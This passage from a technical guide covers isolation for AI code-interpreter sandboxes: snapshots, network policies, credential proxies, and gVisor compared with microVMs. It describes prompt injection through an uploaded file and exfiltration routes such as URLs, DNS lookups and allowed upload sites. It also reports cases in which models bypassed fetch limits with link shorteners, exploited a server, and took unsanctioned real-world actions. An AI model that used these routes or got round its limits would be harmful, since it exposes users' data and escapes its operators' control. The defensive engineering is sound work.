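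Google's default for choosing a snapshot can leak data between customers who share a namespace. When a new pod starts, GKE restores it from the newest snapshot that matches its namespace and configuration. Suppose a provider creates all its sandboxes from one template and saves each customer's session when it goes idle. A new customer's pod has the same configuration, so it could start with the previous customer's sales table already in memory. gVisor wouldn't stop this, because both sandboxes would be working correctly. The provider can prevent the leak by setting a grouping rule that limits each pod to snapshots with the same customer label.

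In Google's default setup, the pod's service account (its identity in the cluster) can read and write snapshots. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox environments with Pod snapshots* describes giving this account access to one folder, but its commands give the account access to the whole storage bucket. If code in one sandbox obtained the account's credentials, it could read or delete every customer's snapshots in that bucket. Google Cloud's *Prepare for Pod snapshots* shows how to restrict the account to one folder. It also describes a better option for services with many customers, in which the node creates short-lived tokens for specific folders and the pod's account needs no access.

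Write access matters because a restored sandbox continues from whatever the files contain. An attacker who could change a customer's snapshot could add code to that customer's next session. Threat Radar's *GCP-2026-061* (2026), a copy of a Google security bulletin, describes a containerd flaw from September 2026 that affected ordinary containers. When restoring a program, containerd took its privileges from the saved files instead of the pod's settings. A malicious checkpoint could therefore run as root with every capability and no seccomp filter, while containerd still reported the restrictions the operator had asked for. Google's Pod snapshots don't use the faulty code.

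### Copies that share random state

A provider can also start many sandboxes from one snapshot. It starts a Jupyter kernel, imports pandas, takes the snapshot before any user arrives, and restores a copy for each session. The snapshot contains no customer data, but every copy starts with identical memory, including values that should be unpredictable.

Python's `random` module, for example, keeps its state in the process's memory. If the module was loaded before the snapshot, two users who each randomly sample 100 sales from tables of the same length will get the same row numbers. That could spoil a statistical analysis without causing an error. It becomes a security problem if a program uses the module to make passwords or identifiers, because one user could predict another's.

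The Jupyter kernel's secret key has the same problem. If the kernel was running when the provider saved the snapshot, every customer's kernel has the same key, and any customer can read it from the connection file. Network rules should still prevent one sandbox from reaching another's ports, but the key no longer adds any protection. The copies also have the same memory layout, so an attacker can study one to learn where things are in the others.

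Google Cloud advises operators to create new random seeds, encryption keys and certificates after every restore. A program inside gVisor can read the special file `/proc/gvisor/checkpoint`, which returns `restore` if the program is running in a restored copy. It can then reset its random generators, create new keys and read any new environment variables from a second file. For Jupyter, the provider also has to replace the connection file, because an ordinary restart would reuse the old key.

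Taking the snapshot before the Jupyter kernel starts avoids most of this work, but each user then has to wait for the kernel to start and pandas to load. A warm pool without snapshots avoids both problems, because each sandbox starts separately and creates its own keys before a user claims it. It is the simpler choice for a service with enough memory to keep idle sandboxes running.

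## How network access and credentials are restricted

An instruction hidden in sales.csv can lead the model to upload the file even if gVisor and the host kernel have no flaws. The damage depends on which addresses the sandbox can reach and which keys and tokens the code can use.

### Three network settings

The table shows what happens to the second and third lines of the running example, and to an attempted theft, under three common settings.

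| Setting | `pip install statsforecast` | Requesting the holiday page | Uploading sales.csv to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Allowlist enforced by a proxy | Works if the package source is on the list | Works only if the site is on the list | Fails, unless an allowed site accepts uploads |
| Open access | Works | Works | Works |

#### No network

Without a network, pip retries several times and then reports that it can't find a matching version of the package. It gives the same error for a misspelled name, so the model may waste several turns trying other spellings. The service can avoid this by stating in the tool's description that the sandbox is offline. It can also install useful packages in advance, such as the Python library `holidays`, which calculates public holidays for many countries without a connection and so makes the third line unnecessary.

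Taking the sandbox offline doesn't restrict the model's other tools. If the model also has a tool that runs on another machine and fetches web pages, the model can read rows of sales.csv in the sandbox's output and put them in the URL of a page on an attacker's server, which will record the URL. The provider has to restrict the fetching tool as well.

#### An allowlist enforced by a proxy

An egress proxy is a server outside the sandbox that makes outgoing connections for it. With the Python package index on the allowlist, the installation goes like this:

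1. pip reads the proxy's address from an environment variable.
2. It asks the proxy for a connection to pypi.org, the main public index of Python packages.
3. The proxy finds that name on its list, looks up the network address and opens the connection.
4. pip and the index exchange encrypted data, which the proxy relays without reading.
5. pip repeats the process for files.pythonhosted.org, which stores the packages themselves.

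The request for the holiday page fails at step 3 if the site isn't on the list. A malicious program can ignore the environment variable and try to connect directly, so a separate network rule has to block every route except the one to the proxy.

This kind of proxy can read the name of the site but not which page the code requests or what it sends. An inspecting proxy can decrypt the traffic because the provider adds the proxy's own certificate to the sandbox image, and programs there accept it in place of the website's. The proxy can then allow downloads, block uploads and log full addresses. However, it handles every customer's decrypted traffic, which makes it a valuable target, and programs with their own built-in list of certificates will stop working. Podala Narasimha recommends giving sandboxes no outside access in most cases, and using an inspecting proxy with human approval when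 a task needs the internet.

Malicious code can also send stolen data out through allowed sites. A large cloud storage service may use one domain name for millions of customers, so a rule that lets the code fetch a public dataset from the service may also let it upload sales.csv to the attacker's account. Anyone with an account can publish to the package index, so the code could also use the attacker's key to publish the sales figures there as a package.

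A provider can supply packages through a mirror, its own server that holds copies of packages and allows only downloads. The provider can also delay new releases for a few days to give other people time to discover malicious ones. Some packages run code during installation, so a malicious package that gets through can do anything the sandbox permits.

#### Open access

With open network access, both lines work, but so does the upload. The code can also send spam or attack other websites from the provider's network addresses.

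Podala Narasimha cites a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, which Meta has formalised. Under this rule, serious harm usually requires a session to combine untrusted input, access to private data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. Removing any one of these greatly limits what an attacker can do. In the sales example, the supplier's notes and the private figures are in the same file, so the provider can't separate the first two and has to restrict the outgoing connection instead. This is a strong reason to analyse uploaded files offline or with a very short allowlist. Open access is easier to justify for a session with nothing private in it, such as one that tests a public software library.

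### How a NetworkPolicy works

In Kubernetes, an operator usually enforces these settings with a NetworkPolicy, an object that lists the connections certain pods may make or receive. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a namespace without any policies allows all traffic in both directions. The operator therefore has to create a policy before the first sandbox starts. This one applies to every pod in a namespace called `sandboxes`:

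```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: sandbox-rules
  namespace: sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
    ports:
    - port: 8888
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: proxy}
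    ports:
    - port: 3128
```

The empty `podSelector` matches every pod in the namespace. Because `policyTypes` includes both incoming traffic (ingress) and outgoing traffic (egress), the policy blocks any traffic it doesn't list. It allows the provider's gateway to connect to the server in each sandbox on port 8888, and each sandbox to connect to the proxy on port 3128. Replies on allowed connections are always permitted.

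The sandboxes can't open connections to each other or to the gateway. This restriction protects Jupyter kernels that share a secret key or sit behind a gateway without an access token.

Google's managed version of Agent Sandbox blocks traffic by default. According to Google Cloud, sandboxed code can't reach unauthorised internal networks or the programs that control the cluster unless the operator adds rules to the SandboxTemplate.

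#### Who enforces the policy

Kubernetes stores the network policy but doesn't enforce it. Tigera's *Get started with Kubernetes network policy* explains that enforcement needs a network plugin, such as Tigera's own Calico. The plugin runs on every node and turns the policy into packet rules on the host's side of the sandbox's virtual network device, where the Sentry can't access them.

If the network plugin doesn't support network policies, the API server still accepts them, but nothing enforces them. Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* notes that the default plugin in the company's Kubernetes service doesn't support them. An operator should therefore test the policy by trying forbidden connections from inside a sandbox.

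Policies can also allow more traffic than they appear to. They contain only rules that allow traffic, and if several apply to one pod, the pod may make every connection that any of them allows, so adding a strict policy does not tighten a loose one. Virtuozzo points out that traffic between a pod and its own node is always allowed, whatever the policy contains, so any service that listens on the node needs its own protection.

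#### Names and addresses

A standard NetworkPolicy works with network addresses and ports, not domain names. The holiday website may change its address without notice, or use a content delivery network that serves thousands of other sites from the same addresses. Some plugins, including Cilium, accept domain names in their own policies. These plugins typically read the answers to name lookups and allow the addresses returned, so other sites at those addresses may become reachable too. A proxy that checks the domain name in each request is more precise.

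Malicious code can send data out of a sandbox through DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, without contacting the attacker directly. Packet Coders' *Kubernetes* warns operators to leave DNS open in their policies because programs in the cluster need it to find one another. But code can put data into the name it looks up, for example by encoding part of a row in front of `.attacker.example`. The cluster's DNS server can't resolve that name itself, so it forwards the query to the attacker's DNS server, which records it.

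A DNS name can have about 250 characters, enough for roughly 140 bytes of data. Sending a 5-million-byte sales.csv in DNS lookups would take about 36,000 of them, or six minutes at 100 per second. The example policy prevents this by blocking all DNS. Programs then need the proxy's numeric address, and the proxy looks up the names of allowed sites for them. A provider that needs DNS inside the sandbox can run a server that answers only for approved names.

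### The cloud metadata server

Cloud virtual machines can usually reach a metadata server, which the cloud company runs at the address 169.254.169.254. Programs can query it for facts about their machine, such as its name and location. If the operator has given the machine an account with access to other cloud services, programs can also get credentials from the server, in the form of a temporary token for that account.

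The metadata server requires no password, on the assumption that every request from the machine comes from the machine's owner. That assumption fails when the machine is a Kubernetes node that runs untrusted code. If a sandbox can reach the server's address, code inside it may get the node's token with one web request and send it to an attacker, who can use it from elsewhere until it expires, often about an hour later.

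The harm depends on what the node's account is allowed to do. The account normally needs to download container images and write logs, but some operators give it much broader rights, such as reading every storage bucket in the project. Google's server responds only to requests that include a particular header. This helps when an attacker tricks an ordinary web server into fetching an address, because the attacker usually can't add headers, but it doesn't stop code in a sandbox, which can send any header.

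On Google's hosted Kubernetes service, pods on gVisor nodes can't reach the node's metadata. Google Cloud warns that this protection doesn't extend to pods in small virtual machines, so an operator who switches to those for a separate guest kernel has to block the metadata server with a network rule. The rule has to block 169.254.169.254 on port 80 if the cluster uses Google's Dataplane V2, and 169.254.169.252 on port 988 if it doesn't.

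A policy that blocks everything by default covers the metadata server automatically. The danger returns when an operator wants to allow the whole internet and writes a rule for `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every address, including internal ones. The rule needs exceptions:

```
egress:
- to:
  - ipBlock:
      cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
      except:
      - 10.0.0.0/8
      - 172.16.0.0/12
      - 192.168.0.0/16
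      - 169.254.0.0/16
```

The first three exceptions are the standard ranges for private networks, where the provider's databases and administration pages are likely to be. The fourth includes the metadata server's address. These exceptions aren't always enough, because some clusters use other ranges internally. According to the Kubernetes documentation, rules of this type also might not apply when the network software rewrites an internal service address to one outside the cluster.

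### Tokens and workload identity

Kubernetes gives each pod a service account and, by default, puts the account's token in a file in every container. Sandboxed code can read the file and use the token to log in to the API server. The default account can do very little, but if an operator has given it permission to list secrets or create pods, every sandbox that uses the account has that permission.

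A sandbox that only runs code doesn't need to call the Kubernetes API server, so the operator should stop the service account token from being mounted by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, which Google's admission rules require. Podala Narasimha also advises putting sandboxes in a namespace whose accounts have no permissions and giving them no network route to the API server, which makes the token useless if someone later turns it back on by mistake.

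Some programs in the cluster need cloud services, such as the program that stores customers' uploads. An older method was to put a permanent key in a file or an environment variable, but anyone who copied the key could use it. The large clouds now offer workload identity, which links a Kubernetes service account to a cloud account and issues short-lived tokens. An operator can also make a token valid for only one receiving service. Operators can then see in the cloud's logs which program used which identity.

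Short-lived tokens limit what an attacker can do after stealing one, but they don't stop code running in the pod, which can request a new token when the old one expires. On gVisor nodes in Google's Kubernetes service, a pod can't use any Google Cloud service until the operator grants its identity a role, and the safest choice for a code interpreter is to grant none.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

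The model sometimes needs a service that requires a key, for example to compare a user's sales.csv with figures in the company's online accounting system. If the provider puts the accounting key in an environment variable, an instruction hidden in the file can lead the model to print the key or send it elsewhere.

An inspecting proxy can hold the key instead:

1. The code sends its request with a placeholder where the key should be.
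2. The proxy identifies the session and checks that it may use this service.
3. It checks the site, the type of request and the path, for example allowing the code to read invoices but not to create payments.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. It removes any copy of the key from the reply before passing the reply to the sandbox.

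The proxy must tie each key to one site. Otherwise the code could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. Step 5 matters because some services include the original request in their error messages. In step 2, the proxy shouldn't rely on the sender's network address alone, because an attacker who controls the Sentry can forge it. A separate proxy connection for each sandbox, or a session token that works only at the proxy, is safer.

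Podala Narasimha's design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters is similar. Tool servers behind a gateway hold the credentials, and the agent has no other route to the cluster. The gateway can also exchange the user's login for a narrower token that names both the user and the agent. The tool servers then allow an action only if both have permission for it, so an agent with broad rights can't do anything for a user that the user isn't allowed to do. Podala Narasimha gives no measurements of how well the design resists attacks.

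Keeping a key outside the sandbox prevents malicious code from stealing the key but not from misusing the service. While the session lasts, the code can make any request the proxy approves. If the accounting key allows invoices to be deleted and the proxy doesn't check for deletions, the code can delete them without having access to the key.

### Testing the restrictions with SandboxEval

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) present *SandboxEval*, a set of 51 small Python tests that check what untrusted code can do in a Linux environment. They ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff may have to run code written by the models it evaluates, and it does so in a separate pod under gVisor, as an ordinary user and with resource limits. Its NetworkPolicy blocks all addresses except a few in the cluster that Kubernetes needs.

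| What the tests try | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about the system | 10 | Seven succeeded, including reading environment variables. Reading sensors, other users and other processes failed |
| List directories and file details | 9 | Succeeded, within the container |
| Change files, their contents or permissions | 17 | Writing was possible only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
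| Communicate with the outside | 8 | All failed |
| Exhaust resources, become root, shut down the system and similar | 7 | All failed |

The outside communication tests include web requests, name lookups, email, text messages and uploads to cloud storage. All of them succeeded when the researchers ran them directly on a laptop, as did the attempt to shut down the machine. The laptop had neither gVisor nor a NetworkPolicy. On Dyff, the communication results depend mainly on the NetworkPolicy, because gVisor's network stack would otherwise have sent the same requests.

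The most useful finding was that the code could read environment variables containing keys, network addresses and hashes. Dyff's developers had already taken most of the recommended precautions, but they still had to review whether the container needed those variables. The finding shows how easily a secret can end up in a sandbox unnoticed, since Kubernetes and other software often add variables automatically, but it doesn't establish that these keys gave access to anything important.

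The failed tests are weaker evidence than the successful ones. To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues replaced many of the riskier actions with safe substitutes, such as checking whether the code had permission to write to a file instead of changing it. They also counted a test as "denied" if it didn't return the expected result, so a test that failed because of a missing library could look like successful protection. The published list has no specific test for the metadata server, the provider's internal services or data hidden in lookups through the cluster's own DNS server.

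An operator could add those tests and run the whole set after each change to the cluster. This takes little effort and would catch a NetworkPolicy that the network plugin silently ignores. The tests wouldn't find an unknown flaw in gVisor or the host kernel, because they use ordinary operations.

### Harm through permitted access

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described what its own models had done with internet access during evaluations and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories:

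- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in Claude's web-fetching tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified them and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

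The models had permission to use the internet, so a stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped, but network rules would have stopped some of these actions. A proxy that allows only downloads would block most web forms, because they normally upload their contents. Anthropic limits the length of web addresses to block attacks carried in the address. The link shorteners bypassed this limit, but an allowlist that left them out would have blocked them.

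The other two categories are harder to block. According to Search Engine Journal, the software flaw was in a university's server, which the model had contacted to use a public analysis tool. An allowlist for that task would probably have included the server. In two other cases, the websites supplied working tokens to every visitor. Keeping the provider's secrets out of the sandbox doesn't prevent the code from using tokens it finds on the web.

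Detection was slow in at least one case. On 18 July a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked it as spam, but Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable. A log of outgoing requests would have recorded the submission within seconds, but a person or an automated monitor would still have had to check the log.

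Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also restricted Claude's internet tools, dropped some public tests and added measures that detect and block these actions. In Anthropic's tests, these measures blocked every case in the report. This is a weak test because the developers already knew those cases, and new ones may look different. In the report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in customer products.

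In August, Anthropic described a classifier that stops a task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. A model that misuses a connection it is meant to have may not trigger the classifier.

An AI model can misuse internet access it has been given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was then standard in the institute's tests of this kind, and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The test conditions were demanding, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary data analysis, but the institute no longer turns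 on internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

Network rules are more dependable than telling a model to leave real systems alone. In its review of the earlier break-ins, Anthropic found that Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A proxy applies the same rules even when the model mistakes the real internet for a simulation.

Providers now also have a legal reason to log outgoing traffic. As Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Trump administration officials announced on the day of Anthropic's report that they were requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. A provider that gives its sandboxes open network access and doesn't log their connections may be unable to tell whom to notify.

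## How virtual machines are used beneath gVisor or in its place

A Kubernetes node that runs gVisor sandboxes is usually itself a virtual machine, on hardware that the cloud company also rents to others. A provider can instead omit gVisor and give each sandbox its own small virtual machine.

### The virtual machine under the node

The cloud company's hypervisor, the software that runs its virtual machines, separates the node from other customers' machines, but it doesn't separate sandboxes on the same node from each other. If 40 users have sandboxes on one node and one of them gets through both of gVisor's layers, that user controls the node's kernel and can read the other 39 users' files, even though the virtual machine is working correctly. To reach another company's virtual machine on the same hardware, the user would also need a flaw in the hypervisor. The hosting company Vercel similarly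 points out that moving ordinary containers to a cloud machine doesn't give each one a separate kernel.

Giving each tenant separate nodes can make the node a barrier between tenants. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) compares two services that ran customers' functions at the time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave each customer separate virtual machines, while Microsoft's Azure ran several customers' containers on one kernel. A Linux kernel bug could therefore expose one customer to another on Azure but not on AWS. Separate nodes are expensive for a code interpreter with thousands of small customers, because most of each node would sit idle.

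gVisor runs easily inside a cloud virtual machine because it needs little from the host. Lewis and Pratt (2020), in *Platform Portability*, list three requirements: creating separate memory spaces, running code in them, and getting control back when the code makes a system call or causes a page fault. Ordinary Linux can do all three without special hardware.

### A microVM for each sandbox

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own guest kernel and few virtual devices. On a Linux host, a part of the host kernel called KVM uses the processor's virtualization features to run the guest's code and keep its memory separate. An ordinary host process called a virtual machine monitor sets up the guest and imitates its disk and network card.

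QEMU, the traditional monitor, can imitate many kinds of computer and had more than 1.4 million lines of code by version 4.2, according to the paper *Firecracker*. That paper introduced Firecracker, the monitor AWS wrote to replace QEMU while keeping KVM. The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020) puts the new monitor at about 50,000 lines of Rust, a memory-safe language. A companion program called the jailer starts each monitor under an unprivileged account, with its own namespaces and cgroups. In 2020 the monitor could make 36 different host system calls, compared with 53 for gVisor's Sentry.

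Kata Containers connects microVMs to Kubernetes. When containerd calls Kata instead of runc or runsc, Kata starts a monitor, boots a guest kernel and creates the pod's containers inside the guest. It works with several monitors, including QEMU, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, so a customer who knows only that a service uses Kata can't tell how much code is exposed. According to shayon.dev, Cloud Hypervisor has features that Firecracker lacks, such as adding memory to a running machine or giving it a physical GPU.

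Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) now offers Kata with Cloud Hypervisor as a sandbox type called `microvm`, alongside `gvisor`. An operator selects it with `runtimeClassName`, on nodes that support it. Containers in one pod share the guest kernel, as they share a Sentry under gVisor. Even a privileged container gets root only in the guest. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* shows how to check that a pod is sandboxed by comparing the kernel version inside it with the node's. It also warns that code in the sandbox can fake the result, so checking the pod's RuntimeClass from outside is more reliable.

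Microsoft's Hyper-V isolation is a similar design with a different hypervisor. Each container runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

### One file read through a microVM

Suppose sales.csv is on the virtual disk of a Firecracker microVM. When pandas reads it, these steps follow:

1. Python makes a `read` system call, which goes to the guest kernel. If that part of the file is already in the guest's page cache, the guest kernel returns it and nothing leaves the virtual machine.
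2. Otherwise, the guest kernel works out which blocks of the virtual disk hold the data. Its disk driver puts a request in memory that the monitor can read, then notifies the virtual disk.
3. The notification causes a VM exit, in which the processor stops running the guest and hands control to KVM. KVM alerts the monitor.
4. The monitor checks the request and makes its own system call to read those blocks from a disk-image file on the host.
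5. The monitor puts the data in the guest's memory, and KVM delivers a virtual interrupt to announce it.
6. The guest kernel adds the data to its page cache and passes Python the part it asked for.

When the guest reads sales.csv, the host kernel handles only a read at some position in one large image file and never receives the file's name. USENIX (2020) contrasts this with gVisor, whose Gofer works with the host's own files. A malicious symbolic link in the guest can't lead to the node's password file, because only the guest kernel interprets the link. Kata can also share a host directory with the guest through a helper process, which brings back some of that risk.

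| Boundary | Code an attacker has to defeat | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Python to guest kernel | Linux's system calls, in the guest's own copy of Linux | Root in one user's virtual machine |
| Guest to monitor | The virtual disk and network card | The monitor process |
| Monitor to node | The jailer's restrictions and the host system calls that the monitor can make | The node and every sandbox on it |
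| Guest directly to node | KVM's code for guest memory, interrupts and VM exits | The node and every sandbox on it |
| Node to cloud hardware | The cloud company's hypervisor | Other companies' virtual machines |

An attacker who exploits KVM bypasses the monitor and the jailer, because KVM runs in the host kernel. Many attacks on KVM or the monitor require root in the guest, so running the Jupyter kernel under an ordinary account still helps.

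### Which barrier is harder to break

Firecracker's developers argue that a virtual machine moves the critical security boundary from the operating system to the processor, supported by comparatively simple software. If code takes over the guest kernel, the processor still blocks access to any memory that KVM hasn't assigned to that guest. The guest also runs real Linux, so most of gVisor's compatibility problems disappear.

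gVisor's developers answer in their *Security Model* that virtual hardware can be riskier than it looks. Some of the code that imitates it, such as the interrupt controller, runs in the host kernel and can be more complex than a simple system call. They add that monitors often run without a sandbox, whereas gVisor imitates no devices and confines the Sentry. The point about monitors doesn't apply to Firecracker when it runs under its jailer. The point about interrupt controllers gained support in June 2026, when a researcher published ITScape. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was the first public escape from a KVM guest on Arm processors, and the flaw was in the virtual interrupt controller.

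Memory safety doesn't determine whether to choose gVisor or a microVM. The Sentry is written in Go, and Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are written in Rust, but all three run on a host kernel written mostly in C. A microVM's guest kernel is also in C, though taking it over exposes only one session.

Google, which created gVisor, tells customers in its documentation that microVMs provide stronger isolation. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". These statements carry some weight because they favour a rival design, but they are judgements about architecture, not measurements. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) argues for microVMs on architectural grounds, while noting that security also depends on the implementation. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) lists what the user of a virtual machine still has to trust: the physical machine, its firmware,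 the host kernel, KVM, the monitor and the administration tools. Nagashima's system for coding agents avoids shared host directories and direct access to physical devices, because each would give an attacker another route to the host.

### How much host code each design runs

Anjali and colleagues tried to measure exposure by counting the lines of host kernel code that each design executes. They ran four small workloads exercising the processor, memory, network and file writing for ten minutes each on Linux 5.4.13. They used lcov to record which lines ran and how often. The gVisor tests used the KVM platform.

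| Design | Different kernel lines executed | Share of 806,318 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Linux without isolation | 63,163 | 7.83% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.59% |
| Ordinary container | 90,595 | 11.23% |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.31% |

gVisor executed slightly more of the host kernel than an ordinary container did, even though the Sentry answers every system call itself. The Sentry still needs the host to supply memory, read files and carry packets, and the KVM platform adds virtualization code. In the network test, gVisor ran about 19,000 lines of Linux's networking code, and the container ran about 17,700 of the same lines. Firecracker ran about 12,400.

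The designs differed far more in how often they ran the kernel code. In the memory test, the container called the kernel's main memory-mapping function more than a million times, gVisor 5,382 times and Firecracker 3,741 times. gVisor's Sentry requests memory from the host in 16 MB pieces and divides them up itself.

Anjali and colleagues suggest that more code potentially means more risk, but caution that small benchmarks give only a hint about security. The count covers the code that four well-behaved programs used, not the code an attacker could reach. For example, none of the four needs the encryption sockets behind Copy Fail, so that code would add nothing to the container's total, but an attacker in the container could still call it. The gap between used and reachable code is much larger for a container, whose filter allows most system calls.

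The line count also doesn't account for who controls the inputs. Reading a file under gVisor runs much of the same host code as in a container, but the Sentry sets the arguments. The count gives a simple check the same weight as a line of complicated memory code. The results also predate Systrap, directfs and the overlay inside the Sentry, all of which changed how gVisor uses the host. The study is good evidence that gVisor still depends on a large part of Linux, but it doesn't show that gVisor is as easy to escape as a container.

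### What the vulnerability records show

gVisor publishes a record of serious vulnerabilities, drawn mainly from Google's security bulletins for GKE. It classes 105 of 109 as "defended", meaning that gVisor blocked them without a change. One is the 2020 networking flaw that Voznika analysed.

These are the other four:

| Year | Problem | Would a virtual machine have prevented it, according to gVisor? |
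|---|---|---|
| 2021 | runsc had a file-path flaw similar to one in runc | No |
| 2022 | Retbleed, a processor flaw | No |
| 2024 | A malicious image could expose host files in containers with GPUs | Yes |
| 2026 | Tenants sharing an NVIDIA GPU could access each other's data | Yes |

The 96% success rate is weak evidence of how strong gVisor is compared with a microVM. Most entries are Linux kernel bugs, and in a microVM most of them would have damaged only the guest's own kernel. The gVisor project also chose the entries. The latest entry is Januscape, from July 2026, so the record includes neither the Gofer flaw nor the Sentry's overlay flaw published that autumn.

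Firecracker's record for 2026 is also mixed. In January, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed that the jailer could overwrite files on the host under certain conditions. AWS's own services weren't affected because they restrict access to the jailer's directory. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reported a memory error, found by Anthropic, in an optional way of connecting virtual devices. A root user in the guest could crash the monitor and, under further conditions, might run code on the host. Rust makes such errors rarer but, like Go, doesn't prevent all of them. The PwnEscape attack described earlier was more serious because it escaped a Firecracker microVM.

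Flaws in KVM, such as ITScape and Januscape, can affect any monitor that uses it. The Hacker News also reports that a separate memory flaw in the same old part of KVM as Januscape was fixed in May 2026. Google has run the kvmCTF programme since 2024 to find such bugs, because Android and Google Cloud both depend on KVM.

Counting CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, can't show which design is safer. gVisor normally assigns none to a flaw that stays within one sandbox. The 2018 shared-memory bug that Nabla Containers' *Discussing Exploitation and Priv Escalation* (2018) analyses would not normally get one today. A bug in a microVM's guest kernel or in KVM does get a number, but it is counted as a Linux vulnerability. Researchers also put different amounts of effort into each project.

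### CPU side channels

A program can sometimes learn another program's data by measuring that program's effects on the processor. Programs on the same processor core share its caches and the tables it uses to predict which instructions come next. If another tenant's calculation brings data into a cache, later reads of that data take less time, and an attacker who measures the difference can infer something about the calculation. Processors also run some instructions early, based on a guess. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces can remain in the cache, including traces of data the program had no right to read.

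gVisor and microVMs both run the sandboxed code directly on a shared processor, so neither removes these channels. gVisor's record describes Retbleed as a possible leak between customers that needed fixes outside gVisor. Virtual machines can have side channels of their own. Devicebase's *USN-7864-1* (2025), a copy of an Ubuntu security notice, describes VMSCAPE. On certain processors, the prediction tables weren't separate enough between a guest and its monitor, so code in the guest might have read sensitive information from the host.

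Many processors run two threads on each core at once, which makes it easier for one program to spy on another. A provider can turn this off or use core scheduling, a Linux feature that keeps programs that don't trust each other from running on the same core at the same time. According to Google Cloud, GKE uses core scheduling only for its gVisor pods. On sandbox nodes, GKE turns the second thread off by default on Intel machines and leaves it on for AMD. Customers pay for every virtual processor either way, so they get less computing capacity for the same price when the second thread is off.

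Updates to the host and the processor's firmware block many known attacks, but new ones keep appearing. Putting tenants on separate physical machines stops them from spying on each other through a shared processor, but few code-interpreter services could afford this for every user.

### Start-up time and memory

Google Cloud compares its two sandbox types:

| | gVisor on GKE | MicroVM on GKE |
|---|---|---|
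| Start time | Less than 200 ms | About 1–2 seconds |
| Extra resources per pod | Low, varying with use | A fixed quarter of a processor and 130 MiB of memory |
| Kernel features | Part of Linux | All of Linux |
| GPUs and TPUs | Some models | None |
| Nodes | Most machine types | Only those with nested virtualization |

The fixed overhead may matter more than the start time. For the pool of 120 waiting sandboxes described earlier, the overhead would double the reserved processors to 60 and raise the reserved memory by a quarter, to about 75 GiB. A start that takes 2 seconds longer adds only about 10 sandboxes to a pool that serves 5 claims a second.

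Firecracker's published figures look much better, but they cover less. The 2020 paper reports a start in under 125 milliseconds, less than 5 MB of overhead, and up to 150 new microVMs per second on one host. Browserbase, which sells hosted web browsers, explains that the memory figure counts only the monitor's overhead, not the memory that the guest's kernel and programs need. The start time is for a minimal guest, whereas GKE has to prepare a whole Kubernetes pod. A provider can avoid much of the delay by restoring a snapshot of a microVM that has already loaded its libraries, but this carries the same risk of shared random state as under gVisor.

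Once running, a microVM handles most system calls inside the guest, which avoids the delay of going through the Sentry. Google therefore recommends microVMs for programs that make many small reads and writes. Anjali and colleagues found that reading a file from the guest's own cache was nearly twice as fast as fetching it from the host's. However, the guest and host may each keep a copy of the same data, using extra memory. Network traffic also passes through two kernels. In the 2020 tests, a network round trip took 371 microseconds with Firecracker, 319 with gVisor and 149 with an ordinary container.

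### The need for nested virtualization

A microVM on an ordinary cloud node needs nested virtualization, which many machine types don't support. Agent Sandbox's guide to running Kata on GKE tells users to choose Intel N2 machines, because on an unsuitable node the pod never finishes starting. Nesting also slows VM exits, since the cloud provider's hypervisor has to handle them before the node's KVM can.

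Nested virtualization also exposes more of that hypervisor to attack. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, warns that one cloud customer could use Januscape to attack another if the provider runs KVM on Intel or AMD hardware and allows nesting. An attacker needed control of a guest's kernel, so code in a nested microVM would probably have had to take over the node first. The public demonstration crashed the host, and some reports claimed a full takeover. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, there were no known real attacks when the flaw became public.

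The cloud company, not the code-interpreter provider, has to fix flaws at this level. In August 2026 Google Cloud announced that it had fixed a flaw in KVM's memory code on all affected hosts without restarting customers' machines. A provider that runs microVMs on its own nodes still has to update KVM there.

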